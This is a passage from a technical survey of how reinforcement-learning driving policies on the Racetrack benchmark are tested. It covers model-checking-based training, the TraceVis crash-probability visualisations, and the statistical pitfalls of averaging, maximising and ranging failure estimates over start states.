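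In the 2023 experiments, evaluation stages also reduced the variance of the return across start cells by up to about 40%, most clearly on Maze. On Barto-big, they did not improve the average goal probability over ordinary deep Q-learning. The researchers trained each type of network several times and reported the best result, which is a poor guide to what a developer can expect from a single training run. The 2021 version reported averages over several runs and found a variance reduction of up to about 50%.

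The researchers also tested the method on MiniGrid, a widely used collection of small grid worlds. Their agent had to reach a goal without hitting a wall or one of six randomly moving obstacles. Each cell's score covered every direction the agent could face and every placement of the obstacles. Training took 40,000 episodes with three evaluation stages. With ordinary deep Q-learning, evaluation stages raised the probability of reaching the goal over the whole grid, especially in narrow passages and far from the goal. With a variant called dueling deep Q-learning, EPR^G raised this probability over the whole grid, while EID^G raised it in the hard places but was slightly worse overall.

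Without evaluation stages, advantage actor-critic, which trains one network to choose actions and another to judge them, failed to find the goal from most start cells on Maze. Adding evaluation stages enlarged the area from which it succeeded, but it still did much worse than deep Q-learning.

The comparisons are fair in training episodes but not in computing time. On Maze, each of Meerkamp's analyses took 447,228 runs and about 230 seconds, while the 1,000 training episodes that followed took about 40 seconds. The 2023 version analyses the network only every 10,000 episodes, which lowers the ratio of analysis time to training time.

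Another weakness is that the weights don't separate avoidable from unavoidable risk. Even perfect driving scores low in the narrow alley, so the program keeps training the network there. It spends much less training on a cell where the network scores 0.9 but could score 1. Meerkamp would have preferred to weight cells by the gap G* − G, but if G* were always available, exact model checking would already have solved the task and there would be no need to train a network.

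A later method by Gros, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, uses regret, usually defined as the gap between the best possible result and the one achieved. According to Scherer (2025), its benefits had been shown only in discrete settings. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that any DSMC-based training also needs a formal model that a program can run.

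### What a start velocity of zero leaves out

A moving car enters most cells at speed, but the heat map does not account for this. In the dead-end corridor from the first section, the map would show the start cell as perfectly safe, although a car that enters it at speed 4 is certain to crash.

The step rule shows which speeds a colour does reflect. If a car at rest in cell p tries to accelerate by a and fails, it stays where it is and tries again. With 20% noise, this gives

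P(p, 0) = 0.8 · P(p + a, a) + 0.2 · P(p, 0),

and therefore P(p, 0) = P(p + a, a). The colour of a cell is the crash probability of a car that has just left it at the lowest possible speed. Higher speeds affect the colour only if the car reaches them later in the same run.

The map gives the right crash probability for a race that starts at rest. If the network accelerates on a long straight and crashes in the bend at its end, those crashes count towards the cells on the straight. The cells in the bend can still look safe, because a car that starts there is slow enough to get round. An engineer who reads the map as showing where crashes happen would then suspect the straight and overlook the bend. The map also does not give the crash probability when the network takes over a car that is already moving. Separate maps for other start velocities would cover some of these cases.

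On Ring, the direction of travel also matters. The two routes meet shortly before the goal, where cars from the top enter the shared cells moving down and cars from the bottom enter them moving up. The map gives each shared cell one colour for both directions, based on the crash probability of a car that starts there at rest.

Evaluation stages have the same limitation, because training episodes and the runs used to calculate scores both start from rest. Meerkamp encountered it in his first design of the weighted replay, which gave each stored move the weight of the cell the car was in at that moment, regardless of its speed. Moves at full speed therefore received weights that DSMC had calculated for a stationary car, and the program often replayed moves that were of little use for learning. He then switched to the weight of the cell where the episode had started, because the car had been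 at rest there.

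## Recording start position, start velocity and place of crash separately

A heat map for cars that start at rest leaves out the start velocity and the place of the crash. Gros, Groß, Gumhold, Hoffmann, Klauck and Steinmetz recorded both for *TraceVis*, their Racetrack visualisation tool published in 2020. Their data contains a separate probability for each combination of start position, start velocity and end cell.

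### One probability for each place of crash

In the earlier experiments, the model checker estimated the probability of the property "the car crashes". For TraceVis, the researchers replaced this property with narrower ones of the form "the car crashes at cell q", one for each cell where a run could end in a crash. They split "the car reaches the goal" by goal cell in the same way. A car that leaves the grid also needs an end cell, so the tool adds a row of boundary cells around the track.

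The result is a table P(p, v, q), the probability that a run from position p with velocity v ends in cell q. A run can crash in only one place, so the crash probability is a sum over all wall and boundary cells q:

P(p, v) = Σ P(p, v, q).

The entries for the goal cells add up to the goal probability.

The step rule from the first section holds for each end cell separately. If a is the acceleration that the policy chooses at (p, v), then

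P(p, v, q) = 0.8 · P(p + v + a, v + a, q) + 0.2 · P(p + v, v, q).

If a move ends the run, the corresponding P on the right-hand side is replaced by 1 when the run ends in q and by 0 when it ends in any other cell.

A toy example is a track with two bends and one dangerous wall cell in each. A car that reaches the second bend crashes there with probability 0.1, regardless of how it got through the first. From one particular start cell, a car crashes in the first bend with probability 0.02 if it starts at rest and 0.4 if it starts at speed 2.

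| Start | Crash in first bend | Crash in second bend | Goal | Total crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | 0.02 | 0.098 | 0.882 | 0.118 |
| Speed 2 | 0.40 | 0.060 | 0.540 | 0.460 |

A heat map for cars that start at rest would show only the 0.118. The table also shows that most of the crash risk is in the second bend for cars that start at rest and in the first bend for cars that start at speed 2.

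Each entry measures the share of runs that end in that cell. The second bend is equally dangerous in both rows, but its entry falls from 0.098 to 0.060 because fewer cars reach it. Dividing each entry by the share of cars that reach the bend gives the crash probability for those cars, which is 0.1 in both rows (0.098/0.98 and 0.060/0.60). Repairing only the first bend should lead to more crashes in the second, because more cars will reach it.

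### What the researchers recorded

The data covers 25 start velocities per cell, with each component between −2 and 2. Barto-small has 233 free cells, so there are 5,825 possible start configurations. The researchers left out those that lead to a crash in the first step and kept 5,473.

The 352 missing starts are about 6% of the total, which suggests that they are the starts that no acceleration could save. For example, a car right beside a wall and heading towards it at speed 2 will hit it even if braking succeeds, because the car still moves one cell. On a straight road six cells wide, starts that no acceleration could save would make up about 7% of the total, while starts that hit a wall unless the car changes its velocity would make up 20%.

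Simulating a certain crash would waste time, but leaving it out affects any figure calculated from the table. If the average crash probability of the 5,473 starts were 0.10, adding 352 certain crashes would raise it to 0.154.

The velocity limit leaves out more, because no run starts at speed 3. In the dead-end corridor from the first section, the crash probability was 0.078 at speed 2 and 0.488 at speed 3, so a table that stops at speed 2 would make the corridor look fairly safe. Higher speeds still affect the table when a car speeds up during a run.

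To save time on Barto-big, the researchers kept traces for only 7 of the 25 velocities. The data covers 3,826 start configurations, which means at least 547 cells at 7 velocities per cell. Keeping all 25 velocities would have meant more than 13,000 starts.

Computing and exporting the data took 17 hours for Barto-small and 20 hours for Barto-big, on 25 virtual machines with eight virtual processors each. On average, each start configuration took one machine about five minutes on Barto-small and eight on Barto-big. The probabilities for Barto-small take up 1.25 MB, while the traces, which record every step of every run, take up 15.3 GB.

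One batch of runs from each combination of start position and velocity is enough to estimate the probability of a crash at every place, because the same runs can be used to count the crashes at each one. Recording crashes by place therefore requires no extra simulation, but each added start velocity requires a new batch of runs for every start position.

The number of traces also helps identify the rule by which modes decided when to stop, which the second section left open. The largest trace file contains 18,270 runs, and another start that the researchers used as an example has 17,530, both slightly below the Okamoto bound's fixed 18,445. A rule in scan_core's *smc.rs*, statistical model checking code that cites a published description of modes, would explain these numbers. It multiplies the Okamoto number by roughly 4P̂(1 − P̂), with a small correction that keeps the result above zero.

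For ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05, this rule requires about 18,440 runs when half of them crash, about 7,000 when a tenth crash and about 490 when none do. The researchers' map of the number of runs per start cell on the three standard tracks used a colour scale with a similar range, from under 512 to 16,384 or more, so modes probably used this rule or a similar one. The stated 95% confidence is approximate because the rule's inequality contains the true probability P, which the program replaces with its estimate. The rule is still much more conservative than the Chow–Robbins method.

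### Looking at one part of the table at a time

The start position, start velocity and end cell have two coordinates each, so every probability in the table depends on six numbers. A single picture cannot show all six clearly, so TraceVis lets the user select a start position, a start velocity or both, and displays the matching part of the table on a three-dimensional model of the track.

Each track cell is a box. The user selects a velocity, and the colour of each box shows the total crash probability for a car that starts there with that velocity. The user can also make the height of the boxes show the same value, so that dangerous starts stand out. Velocity zero gives the heat map from the previous section, and each of the other 24 velocities has its own map.

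To see where the crashes happen, the user selects a single start configuration. A yellow box marks its position and a bent arrow shows its velocity. Bars then appear on the walls and the goal line, and the height of the bar at cell q is P(p, v, q).

These bars help because the heat map tends to darken a straight when the crashes happen in the bend at its end. When the user selects a cell on the straight, the tall bars appear in the bend. The bars don't show whether the network's mistake was taking the bend badly or arriving too fast, so the tool also displays the traces for the engineer to check.

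The user can also select all 25 velocities at once. TraceVis then draws thinner bars, and each bar's colour and place within the cell show its start velocity. The box under a start position can still have only one colour, so it hides most of the 25 crash probabilities, and the user chooses whether it shows their minimum, maximum or range (maximum minus minimum).

The researchers used this view on Barto-small to examine a cell just before the last bend. The network was very likely to reach the goal from most start velocities, but from two of them it tended to cut the corner and crash, although neither pointed straight at a wall. The heat map for cars at rest had already shown a somewhat higher risk around this bend, but it could not show the much greater danger at these two velocities.

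The same view showed that some cars that started straight towards a wall did not crash. The cause was a wrong initial value in the Racetrack model, which the researchers had introduced when they adapted the model to export data for TraceVis. Neither a map for cars at rest nor more runs would have revealed the error. Checking a few starts with an obvious outcome is a quick test of the simulator, and the starts that the researchers left out of the table are well suited to it, since all of them should crash.

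### Errors over thousands of estimates

A 95% confidence level applies to a single estimate. If each of 5,473 intervals has a 5% chance of missing its true value, about 274 of them will miss. The program simulates each start separately, so the number of misses has a standard deviation of only about 16. The probability that all the intervals are right is 0.95⁵⁴⁷³, which is practically zero.

For the Okamoto bound, 274 is an upper limit because the bound is conservative. Even at P = 0.5, where errors are largest, an estimate from 18,445 runs is off by more than 0.01 only about 0.7% of the time. At that rate, the table would still contain up to about 36 wrong estimates, with no indication of which ones they are.

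A tester who wants all m estimates to be right at once can divide the permitted failure probability among them. The probability that at least one estimate fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. If each of these is at most κ/m, the sum is at most κ. Putting κ/m in place of κ in the Okamoto formula gives

n ≥ ln(2m/κ) / (2ε²).

For m = 5,473, ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05, each start needs 61,483 runs instead of 18,445, so the whole table takes about 336 million runs instead of 101 million. With this many runs, the probability is at least 95% that all 5,473 estimated crash probabilities are within 0.01 of their true values.

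The number of runs needed per start grows slowly as the table gets larger, because m appears inside a logarithm. A table with a million starts would need 87,522 runs for each start. Large tables need many runs in total because they have many starts.

These figures cover only the total crash probability of each start. If every start has 100 possible end cells and the tester wants a guarantee for each entry, m rises to 547,300 and the number of runs per start to 84,509.

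An error of 0.01 is too coarse for many of these entries. If a car crashes with probability 0.2 and its crashes are spread evenly over 50 wall cells, each entry is 0.004, less than half the permitted error. The data can give a more precise estimate. If 74 of 18,445 runs end in one cell, the Clopper–Pearson interval for that entry alone is about 0.0032 to 0.0050. An interval based on the number of crashes in each cell is therefore more useful here than one fixed error for the whole table.

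Searching the table for extreme values adds a bias. Suppose the true crash probability from one cell is 0.3 at all 25 velocities, and the tester makes 1,000 runs for each. The largest of the 25 estimates will be about 0.328 on average, because the search picks out estimates that are too high by chance. The range will be about 0.057, although the true range is 0. With 18,445 runs per velocity, the largest estimate falls to about 0.307 and the range to about 0.013. The TraceVis data has enough runs to keep this bias small, but it would be serious in a test with a few hundred runs per start.

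The bias is easy to remove by retesting the suspicious starts with fresh runs. A joint guarantee for 100 selected starts requires 41,471 runs per start, or about 4 million in total, compared with 336 million for the whole table. However, this shortcut misses any dangerous start whose first estimate was too low for it to be selected.

### Displaying the network's own estimates

Simulation measures the outcomes of a network's decisions. *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack* (Groß, Klauck and colleagues, 2022) extends TraceVis to show how the network rates its options. The display uses the network's nine outputs, called Q-values, each of which estimates the return from one acceleration.

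The user again selects start positions and velocities, and the tool draws a small symbol, or glyph, for each combination. There are three types:

- The Chosen Action glyph is a coloured drop that points in the direction of the acceleration with the highest Q-value. If the network chooses not to accelerate, the drop becomes a black circle.
- The Directional Aggregation glyph is a drop that points in the average direction of all the accelerations, weighted by their Q-values.
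- The Q-Glyph shows all nine values. Eight spikes around the edge stand for the eight directions and a ring in the centre for no acceleration. The spikes point outwards for positive values and inwards for negative ones.

The averaging in the Directional Aggregation glyph can hide a clear preference that the Q-Glyph shows. Suppose the network gives a Q-value of 90 to accelerating left, 90 to accelerating right and 0 to everything else. The two directions cancel out, and the glyph is the same black circle as when all nine accelerations have the same Q-value.

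The tool can also stack the glyphs of several networks above the same cell, so an engineer can compare versions saved during training, networks trained with different discount factors, or networks that differ only in the random seed. In one example on Maze, the final network stood still in several places where an earlier version had driven towards the goal, because slight changes in the Q-values had put a different action first.

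Reading Q-values is much faster than simulation because each start state takes only one network call. The tool evaluated ten networks on all 233 free cells of Barto-small at 25 velocities in about a quarter of a second. Reading Q-values also has no sampling error, since the network always gives the same output for the same state.

The display is fast but can be inaccurate, because a Q-value is only the network's prediction. In this set-up, no run could have a return below −100, yet some networks predicted returns below −1,500. By default, the tool clips values to the range from −100 to 100, so a prediction of −150 looks the same as one of −1,500. Even an accurate Q-value would not give the crash probability, because the return also depends on how long the car takes to reach the goal. The display is most useful for choosing which starts to simulate.

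Groß and colleagues tested the tool with 20 people who already knew about MDPs and neural network training. Participants answered 84% of the multiple-choice questions about single networks correctly. When they searched for regions where further training had made a network worse, 95% of their answers were correct. They found the stacks harder to read, and 55% preferred the simple Chosen Action glyph. The results are encouraging for trained users, but the study had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether participants would have done as well with ordinary heat maps.

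Both displays require a state made up only of the car's own position and velocity. In *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (2025), Gros, Groß and colleagues added traffic to a Racetrack-like game and considered it very unclear how to extend the earlier displays to it. With traffic, each combination of position and velocity covers a huge number of situations that differ in where the other cars are. Their new tool instead uses a set of recorded runs to count how often, at each position on the map, the car crashed or came within three steps of a collision.

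## What averages, maxima and ranges over start states hide

If a tester tries 25 start velocities in a track cell, the cell has 25 crash probabilities, but a map can give it only one colour. A single safety figure for the whole track has to summarise thousands of probabilities. Aggregation replaces several such values with one, usually their mean, maximum, minimum or range, and each of these discards different information.

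### Four rules for combining crash probabilities

For a fixed start position p, give each tested start velocity v a weight w(v), so that the weights add up to 1. The weighted mean of the crash probabilities at p is

M(p) = Σ w(v) · P(p, v),

where the sum runs over all tested velocities. With 25 velocities and equal weights, each w(v) is 1/25. The maximum is the largest of the values P(p, v), the minimum is the smallest, and the range is the maximum minus the minimum.

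A tester can also fix the velocity and combine the values of all start positions. The result indicates how dangerous that velocity is on the track as a whole, but not where the danger lies. Combining the values over all positions and velocities gives one number for the whole track.

Aggregating first within each cell and then across cells can give a different result from aggregating over all starts at once. The TraceVis data for Barto-small has 5,473 starts in 233 cells, so some cells have fewer than 25 velocities. In a constructed example, an open cell has 25 velocities with a crash probability of 0.02 each, and a corner cell has 16 with a crash probability of 0.5 each. The mean of the two cell means is 0.26, but the mean over all 41 starts is 0.207 because the corner cell has fewer starts. Ranges can also differ. If every start in one cell crashes and no start in another does, the range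 is 0 within each cell but 1 over both cells together.

### Two policies with the same map

Another constructed example is a corridor one cell wide with free cells 0, 1 and 2 and a wall at 3. The car starts in cell 0, and each acceleration fails with probability 0.2. One policy brakes whenever the car is moving. A second, faulty policy does the same except at speed 2, where it keeps its speed.

For the braking policy, the crash probabilities are as follows:

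- At speed 0, the car stays where it is, so the probability is 0.
- At speed 1, the car reaches the wall only if braking fails three times in a row, which has probability 0.2³ = 0.008.
- At speed 2, the first braking attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 and takes the car to cell 1 at speed 1. From there, two failures in a row cause a crash, with probability 0.04. If the first attempt fails, the car arrives in cell 2 still at speed 2, and even successful braking then carries it one cell further, into the wall. The total is 0.8 · 0.04 + 0.2 · 1 = 0.232.

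With the faulty policy, a car at speed 2 moves to cell 2 and then hits the wall, so its crash probability is 1. The crash probabilities at speeds 0 and 1 stay the same. A heat map for cars at rest would therefore show the start cell as perfectly safe under both policies.

Over starting speeds 0, 1 and 2, both the mean and the maximum failure probability show the fault. The equal-weight mean is 0.08 for the braking policy and 0.336 for the faulty one, and the maxima are 0.232 and 1. Adding speed 3 raises the braking policy's maximum to 1 as well, so the maximum no longer distinguishes the two policies. At speed 3, even a successful first braking attempt leaves the car in cell 2 at speed 2, where it cannot stop in time. This start is doomed, meaning that the car crashes under every policy.

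| Start speed | Braking policy | Faulty policy | Lowest achievable | Avoidable part, faulty policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.232 | 1 | 0.232 | 0.768 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Over all four speeds, both policies have a maximum failure probability of 1, a minimum of 0 and a range of 1. Only the mean differs, at 0.31 for the braking policy and 0.502 for the faulty one. This problem is common on a real track, because a car beside a straight wall and heading towards it at speed 2 cannot avoid crashing. A map of maxima that includes such starts would show 1 along every wall, however good the network.

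The TraceVis researchers left out starts that crash in the first step. This excludes the start beside the wall, but not the start in the corridor at speed 3, which may not lead to a crash until the second step. It is safer to subtract the lowest achievable crash probability P*(p, v) from the policy's crash probability P(p, v), as in the comparison with the best policy on Barto-big. The maximum difference over the four speeds is 0 for the braking policy and 0.768 for the faulty one.

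To find the largest gap between P and P*, the tester has to subtract P* from P at each start state before taking the maximum. In the corridor, P and P* both have a maximum of 1, so subtracting the maxima gives 0 and hides the fault. The order makes no difference for a mean, so the mean gap of 0.192 equals the difference between the two means, 0.502 − 0.31.

Exact model checking provides P* on small maps, but on larger ones a tester has to estimate it, and a poor estimate can make doomed starts look like faults again. The regret-based training method by Gros and colleagues estimates the best achievable score of a state from the best score recorded so far for nearby states. If no nearby scores have been recorded, it assumes a perfect score is possible. This works well in training because it sends the network to states it has not trained on. In a safety report, the same assumption would make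 a doomed start with no tested neighbours look like the worst fault on the track.

### Two dangerous velocities out of 25

Suppose a cell has 25 start velocities, 23 with a crash probability of 0.02 and two with 0.9. The equal-weight mean is (23 · 0.02 + 2 · 0.9)/25 = 0.0904. The table compares this cell with four other hypothetical cells.

| Cell | Crash probabilities | Mean | Minimum | Maximum | Range |
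|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 at 0.02, two at 0.9 | 0.0904 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 25 at 0.0904 | 0.0904 | 0.0904 | 0.0904 | 0 |
| 3 | one at 0.02, 24 at 0.9 | 0.8648 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 23 at 0.12, two at 1 | 0.1904 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 5 | one at 0.02, 23 at 0.0583, one at 0.9 | 0.0904 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.88 |

Cells 1 and 2 have the same mean, although cell 2 has no especially dangerous velocity. Cells 1 and 3 have the same minimum, maximum and range, although a car in cell 3 is in serious danger at almost every velocity. TraceVis offers only those three rules for colouring a cell, so cells 1 and 3 would look alike under every setting until the user opened the bars for the individual velocities. Adding the mean as a fourth option would let users tell them apart.

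The range is the easiest of the four to misread. A small range means only that the start velocity has little effect on the failure probability. The range is the same for cells 1 and 4, although every start velocity is more dangerous in cell 4. It is also 0 both for a cell where no start crashes and for one where every start does.

Cells 1 and 5 have the same values for all four figures, and the figures don't identify the dangerous velocities. The two dangerous velocities in cell 1 could be any of the 300 possible pairs out of 25, and the row in the table would be the same. Counting the velocities whose failure probability is above a limit such as 0.5 helps a little, because the count is 2 in cell 1, 24 in cell 3 and 1 in cell 5, but an engineer who wants to repair the policy still needs the list of velocities.

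The numbers are invented, but the pattern of cell 1 occurred on Barto-small. In one cell before the last bend, the network tended to crash from two of the 25 start velocities. Even if it had always crashed from those two and never from the other 23, the equal-weight mean would have been only 0.08. The crash probability from rest was below 0.1 in most of Barto-small, so this mean would not have stood out.

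The researchers say they would have missed this behaviour if they had combined the start velocities or fixed them at zero. The claim is right for a mean but too strong for a maximum, which would have marked the cell as dangerous without revealing which velocities were responsible. The example comes from one network and one cell, so it shows that the problem occurs in practice but not how often.

### Averages over the whole track

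A mean over the whole track can hide much more. If the crash probability at 54 of the 5,473 starts on Barto-small rose from 0 to 1 and the other starts stayed the same, the equal-weight average would rise by 0.00987. This is less than 0.01, the error that the DSMC experiments allow in a single estimate.

The 54 starts could be all 25 velocities in two neighbouring cells plus four other starts, or a single velocity in almost a quarter of the cells. Either pattern would be a clear fault, but a tester who accepts any average crash probability below 0.01 would approve the policy if the other starts were safe.

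A pooled estimate is a single failure rate computed from runs with randomly drawn start states. More runs make it more precise but don't show whether failures are concentrated in a few start states. With 18,445 runs, about 182 would start from the 54 bad configurations and crash, giving an estimate of about 0.0099 with a 95% interval of roughly ±0.0014. A policy that crashes in 1% of runs from every start would give almost the same result. Recording where each run started could distinguish the two cases, because the first policy's crashes would all come from the same few starts.

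For its frozen lake example, *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* recommends comparing the average rewards of simulated runs under the expert and learned policies, instead of measuring accuracy over all states. This weights each state by how often runs visit it, so a wrong move beside a hole on the usual route becomes easy to detect. If the hole is away from that route, the average reward hides the fault, as accuracy over all states does.

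Pooling has also hidden a large difference in a system closer to practical use. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) analysed TaxiNet, a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading from camera images. It is part of an experimental Boeing system that keeps the aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones.

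The researchers used these error rates to build a probabilistic model of the aircraft and calculate how likely it was to stray too far from the line within 40 steps. If at least 90% of runs start on the line and pointing straight ahead, the failure probability is at most 0.030 in bright light and 0.551 in the dark. Pooling the bright and dark images gave an upper bound of 0.307, which is about ten times the bound for bright light and little more than half the bound for the dark.

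The pooled model draws the lighting afresh at every step, as if day and night alternated at random while the aircraft was moving, so the pooled figure is not simply a weighted mean of the other two figures. Pooling conditions inside a model can therefore describe a situation that never occurs, which is worse than averaging two correct results. Lighting is part of the environment, not the start state, but the same mistake is possible with start velocities.

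### Reasons to combine the values anyway

Readers cannot take in 5,473 separate probabilities. A map of the maxima over start velocities reduces them to one colour for each of 233 cells and, apart from sampling error, shows every cell that contains a dangerous start. Readers lose very little by using the map to decide where to look, because the separate values are still in the table. The loss is serious when the map or the average is the only result reported.

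For some questions, the average is the answer. If w(p, v) is the share of real drives that start from (p, v), then

expected number of crashes in N drives = N · Σ w(p, v) · P(p, v).

Neither the maximum nor the range can replace the weighted mean in this formula, and relying on them can lead to the wrong repair. Suppose that human drivers hand over control to the network a million times in cell 1 of the table above, and 0.5% of these handovers happen at the two dangerous velocities. The expected number of crashes is 995,000 · 0.02 + 5,000 · 0.9 = 24,400. Making the two dangerous velocities as safe as the others would prevent 4,400 crashes, while halving the crash probability at the other 23 would prevent 9,950.

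Equal weights would give 90,400 crashes instead of 24,400, because equal weighting counts the two dangerous velocities as 8% of handovers. An equal-weight mean is therefore a poor forecast unless all starts are equally common. It is still useful for measuring how evenly a policy has learned its task.

Often the tester does not know the real weights, or they may change after the controller goes into use. Watson and colleagues therefore allow a set of weightings. They write the failure probability as x · b, where x lists the share of runs that begin in each start state and b lists the failure probability from each of those states. They then use linear programming, a standard method for optimising such sums, to find the allowed weighting with the highest failure probability.

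With a single limit on the weights, the worst-case crash probability is easy to find by hand. If at most 10% of handovers in cell 1 happen at the dangerous velocities, the crash probability is highest when the full 10% do, which gives 0.9 · 0.02 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.108. This lies between the mean for the expected weights, 0.0244, and the maximum, 0.9.

If s is the share of handovers at the dangerous velocities, the crash probability is 0.02 + 0.88s. To keep it below 0.05, s must stay below about 3.4%. This limit is probably more useful to the operator of such a car than any single crash probability, because the operator can check whether s stays below it.

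How much the weighting of start states matters depends on the task. Watson and colleagues also modelled a small race car from the F1Tenth competition, which steers by laser distance measurements. A run failed if the car hit the edge of the track or took too long over a section. On a track with four left turns, the worst-case failure probability was 0.338 if at least 90% of runs started in the middle and facing straight ahead, and 0.804 if at least 90% started on the right-hand side. On a track with four right turns, the same change in starts raised it from 0.069 to 0.213. On a track with a right turn, two straights and a left turn, it stayed between 0.51 and 0.53, so testing only on that track would wrongly suggest that the choice of starts hardly matters.

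### Comparing two policies

One policy can crash less often than another from every start state and still have a higher overall crash rate if the tests of the two policies weight the start states differently. This can happen by accident when the number of runs depends on their results. The stopping rule from the previous section, for instance, requires far more runs when half of them crash than when none do. If the tester then divides all crashes by all runs, each start state is weighted by its number of runs, which depends on the policy.

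In the following constructed example, each policy has one easy and one hard start, and the estimates happen to equal the true values.

| Policy | Start | Crash probability | Runs | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Easy | 0 | 489 | 0 |
| Careful | Hard | 0.50 | 18,441 | 9,220 |
| Reckless | Easy | 0.10 | 7,030 | 703 |
| Reckless | Hard | 0.55 | 18,306 | 10,068 |

The careful policy has the lower crash probability from both starts, yet 48.7% of its runs end in a crash (9,220 of 18,930), compared with 42.5% for the reckless policy (10,771 of 25,336). The reckless policy looks better because its crashes from the easy start caused the program to make more runs from that start.

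The tester can prevent this reversal by estimating the failure probability at each start separately and giving each start the same weight for both policies. With equal weights for the two starts, the averages are 0.25 for the careful policy and 0.325 for the reckless one. Other shared weights cannot reverse the order either. If P₁ is at most P₂ at every start, every term of Σ w · (P₁ − P₂) is zero or negative, so the first policy cannot have the higher average.

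When each of two policies is safer from some start states, which one has the lower average failure probability can depend on how the starts are weighted, even if the same weights are used for both. Suppose one policy crashes with probability 0.01 from slow starts and 0.5 from fast ones, and another with probability 0.05 and 0.2. The first has the lower average only if fewer than about 12% of starts are fast. A comparison of averages should therefore state the mix of starts.

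### Noise raises maxima and ranges

The largest of several estimates tends to be too high, as the previous section showed for 25 velocities with the same true crash probability. Let v* be the velocity with the highest true crash probability. In every test, the largest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for v*, which is correct on average. On average, the largest estimate is therefore at least as high as the true maximum, and strictly higher if another velocity can get a higher estimate than v* by chance.

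The general proof is in van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, together with an upper limit on the bias. For m independent estimates, the bias is at most

√((m − 1)/m · Σ Var(P̂ᵢ)).

For the previous section's example with 1,000 runs per velocity, the limit is about 0.071. The actual bias was about 0.028, so the limit holds but is rather loose here.

*Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) notes that the bias is particularly large when the true values are almost equal. In cell 1 of the earlier table, the highest estimate comes from one of the two dangerous velocities, and with 1,000 runs each the maximum averages about 0.905 instead of 0.9. If all 25 velocities had a true crash probability of 0.02, the maximum with only 100 runs each would average about 0.05, more than twice the true value. A map of maxima based on few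 runs can therefore make the crash probability seem to vary within a cell when it doesn't.

The tester can also do the retest from the previous section with existing runs, using half of them to pick the worst velocity and the other half to estimate its crash probability. The velocity picked is sometimes not the worst, so this method underestimates the maximum on average. According to van Hasselt, no estimator of the maximum is unbiased in general.

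His main concern is choosing the best of several algorithms, where a low estimate is the cautious one. For crash probabilities, the plain maximum is the cautious estimate, and the split-sample estimate makes the controller look safer than it is. A tester who retests a start should therefore report the result as the crash probability of that start. An upper limit for the worst start on the track requires the joint guarantee from the previous section.

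Noise widens the range at both ends by raising the maximum and lowering the minimum. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found the same problem in fairness research, where researchers measure how much a model's accuracy differs between groups of people. They divided 5,000 simulated people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups and tested six common measures of these differences, including the range. All six overstated the differences, and they did so more when there were more groups with fewer people in each.

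The same thing would happen on Racetrack if a tester added start velocities without adding runs. Suppose the true crash probability is 0.3 at every velocity, so the true range is 0, and the tester has 25,000 runs in total. The range of the estimates averages 0.057 with 25 velocities, as in the previous section, but only about 0.015 with five. The tester could easily conclude that the test with 25 velocities had uncovered a weakness at some of them.

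For the variance between groups, Lum and colleagues use a correction that subtracts the average sampling variance. With m velocities and n runs for each, the corrected variance is

S² − (1/m) · Σ P̂ᵢ(1 − P̂ᵢ)/n,

where S² is the ordinary sample variance of the m estimates. In the example with 25 velocities, S² averages 0.00021 and so does the correction, so the result is about 0, as it should be. If the result is negative, the researchers replace it by 0.

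The bootstrap, a common method for calculating an interval for this variance, repeatedly draws new samples from the recorded data, which adds the sampling noise a second time. In the paper's simulations, the usual 95% bootstrap intervals for the uncorrected variance contained the true value in at most 15.4% of cases. With a second correction for the added noise, coverage rose to between 93% and 99.7%.

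In a set of income data, a model's true positive rate appeared to differ between racial groups and between age groups when the intervals were uncorrected. After the correction, the rates may not have differed. When a test has few runs per start state, the corrected variance measures spread better than the range does. With more than 18,000 runs per start state, the correction hardly matters, and neither measure identifies the dangerous velocities.

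### Adding up crashes in different places

The crash probability P(p, v) already adds up crashes in all places, so it doesn't show where the car crashes. In a hypothetical example, a car approaches a bend from one cell at two possible velocities. At the first, it cuts the corner and hits the inner wall with probability 0.3. At the second, it runs wide and hits the outer wall with probability 0.3. The total is 0.3 at both velocities, so the mean and maximum are 0.3 and the range is 0.

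The network turns too early at the first start velocity and brakes too late at the second, but these figures could lead a reader to think that the start velocity does not matter. If an engineer retrains the network, the car may run wide at both velocities while the totals stay the same, and the engineer might conclude that nothing has changed.

Keeping the crash places separate solves this, but adding their maxima can then overstate the crash probability. The highest value over the two velocities is 0.3 for the inner wall and 0.3 for the outer wall. These add up to 0.6, twice the crash probability of either start, because the two maxima come from different starts. TraceVis avoids this problem by drawing a separate bar for each velocity.

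Dividing crash locations too finely can also hide a problem. If a car that runs wide is equally likely to hit any of ten neighbouring wall cells, a total crash probability of 0.3 becomes ten entries of 0.03. A tester who ranks entries by size would put each of these below an isolated cell with 0.05, although running wide causes six times as many crashes. Adding the probabilities of neighbouring cells before ranking gives the right order.

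A car can still hit the same piece of outer wall for two different reasons: the network steered it into the bend too fast, or the network output a braking action in time but the braking failed. Both kinds of crash count towards the same bar, and only the sequence of moves in each run distinguishes them.

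## Inspecting individual traces

A trace contains the sequence of moves, which the bars on the walls don't show. For each step, it records the car's position and velocity, the acceleration the policy chose, and whether noise cancelled that acceleration. Klauck and her colleagues extended the modes checker to write these records to a file during the ordinary test runs, so collecting them requires no extra simulation.

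A tester needs all four entries to explain a crash. In the corridor from the previous section, the free cells are 0, 1 and 2, the wall is at 3, and each acceleration fails with probability 0.2. The table describes three runs that start in cell 0.

| Run | Policy | Start speed | Chosen acceleration | Noise | Cause of the crash |
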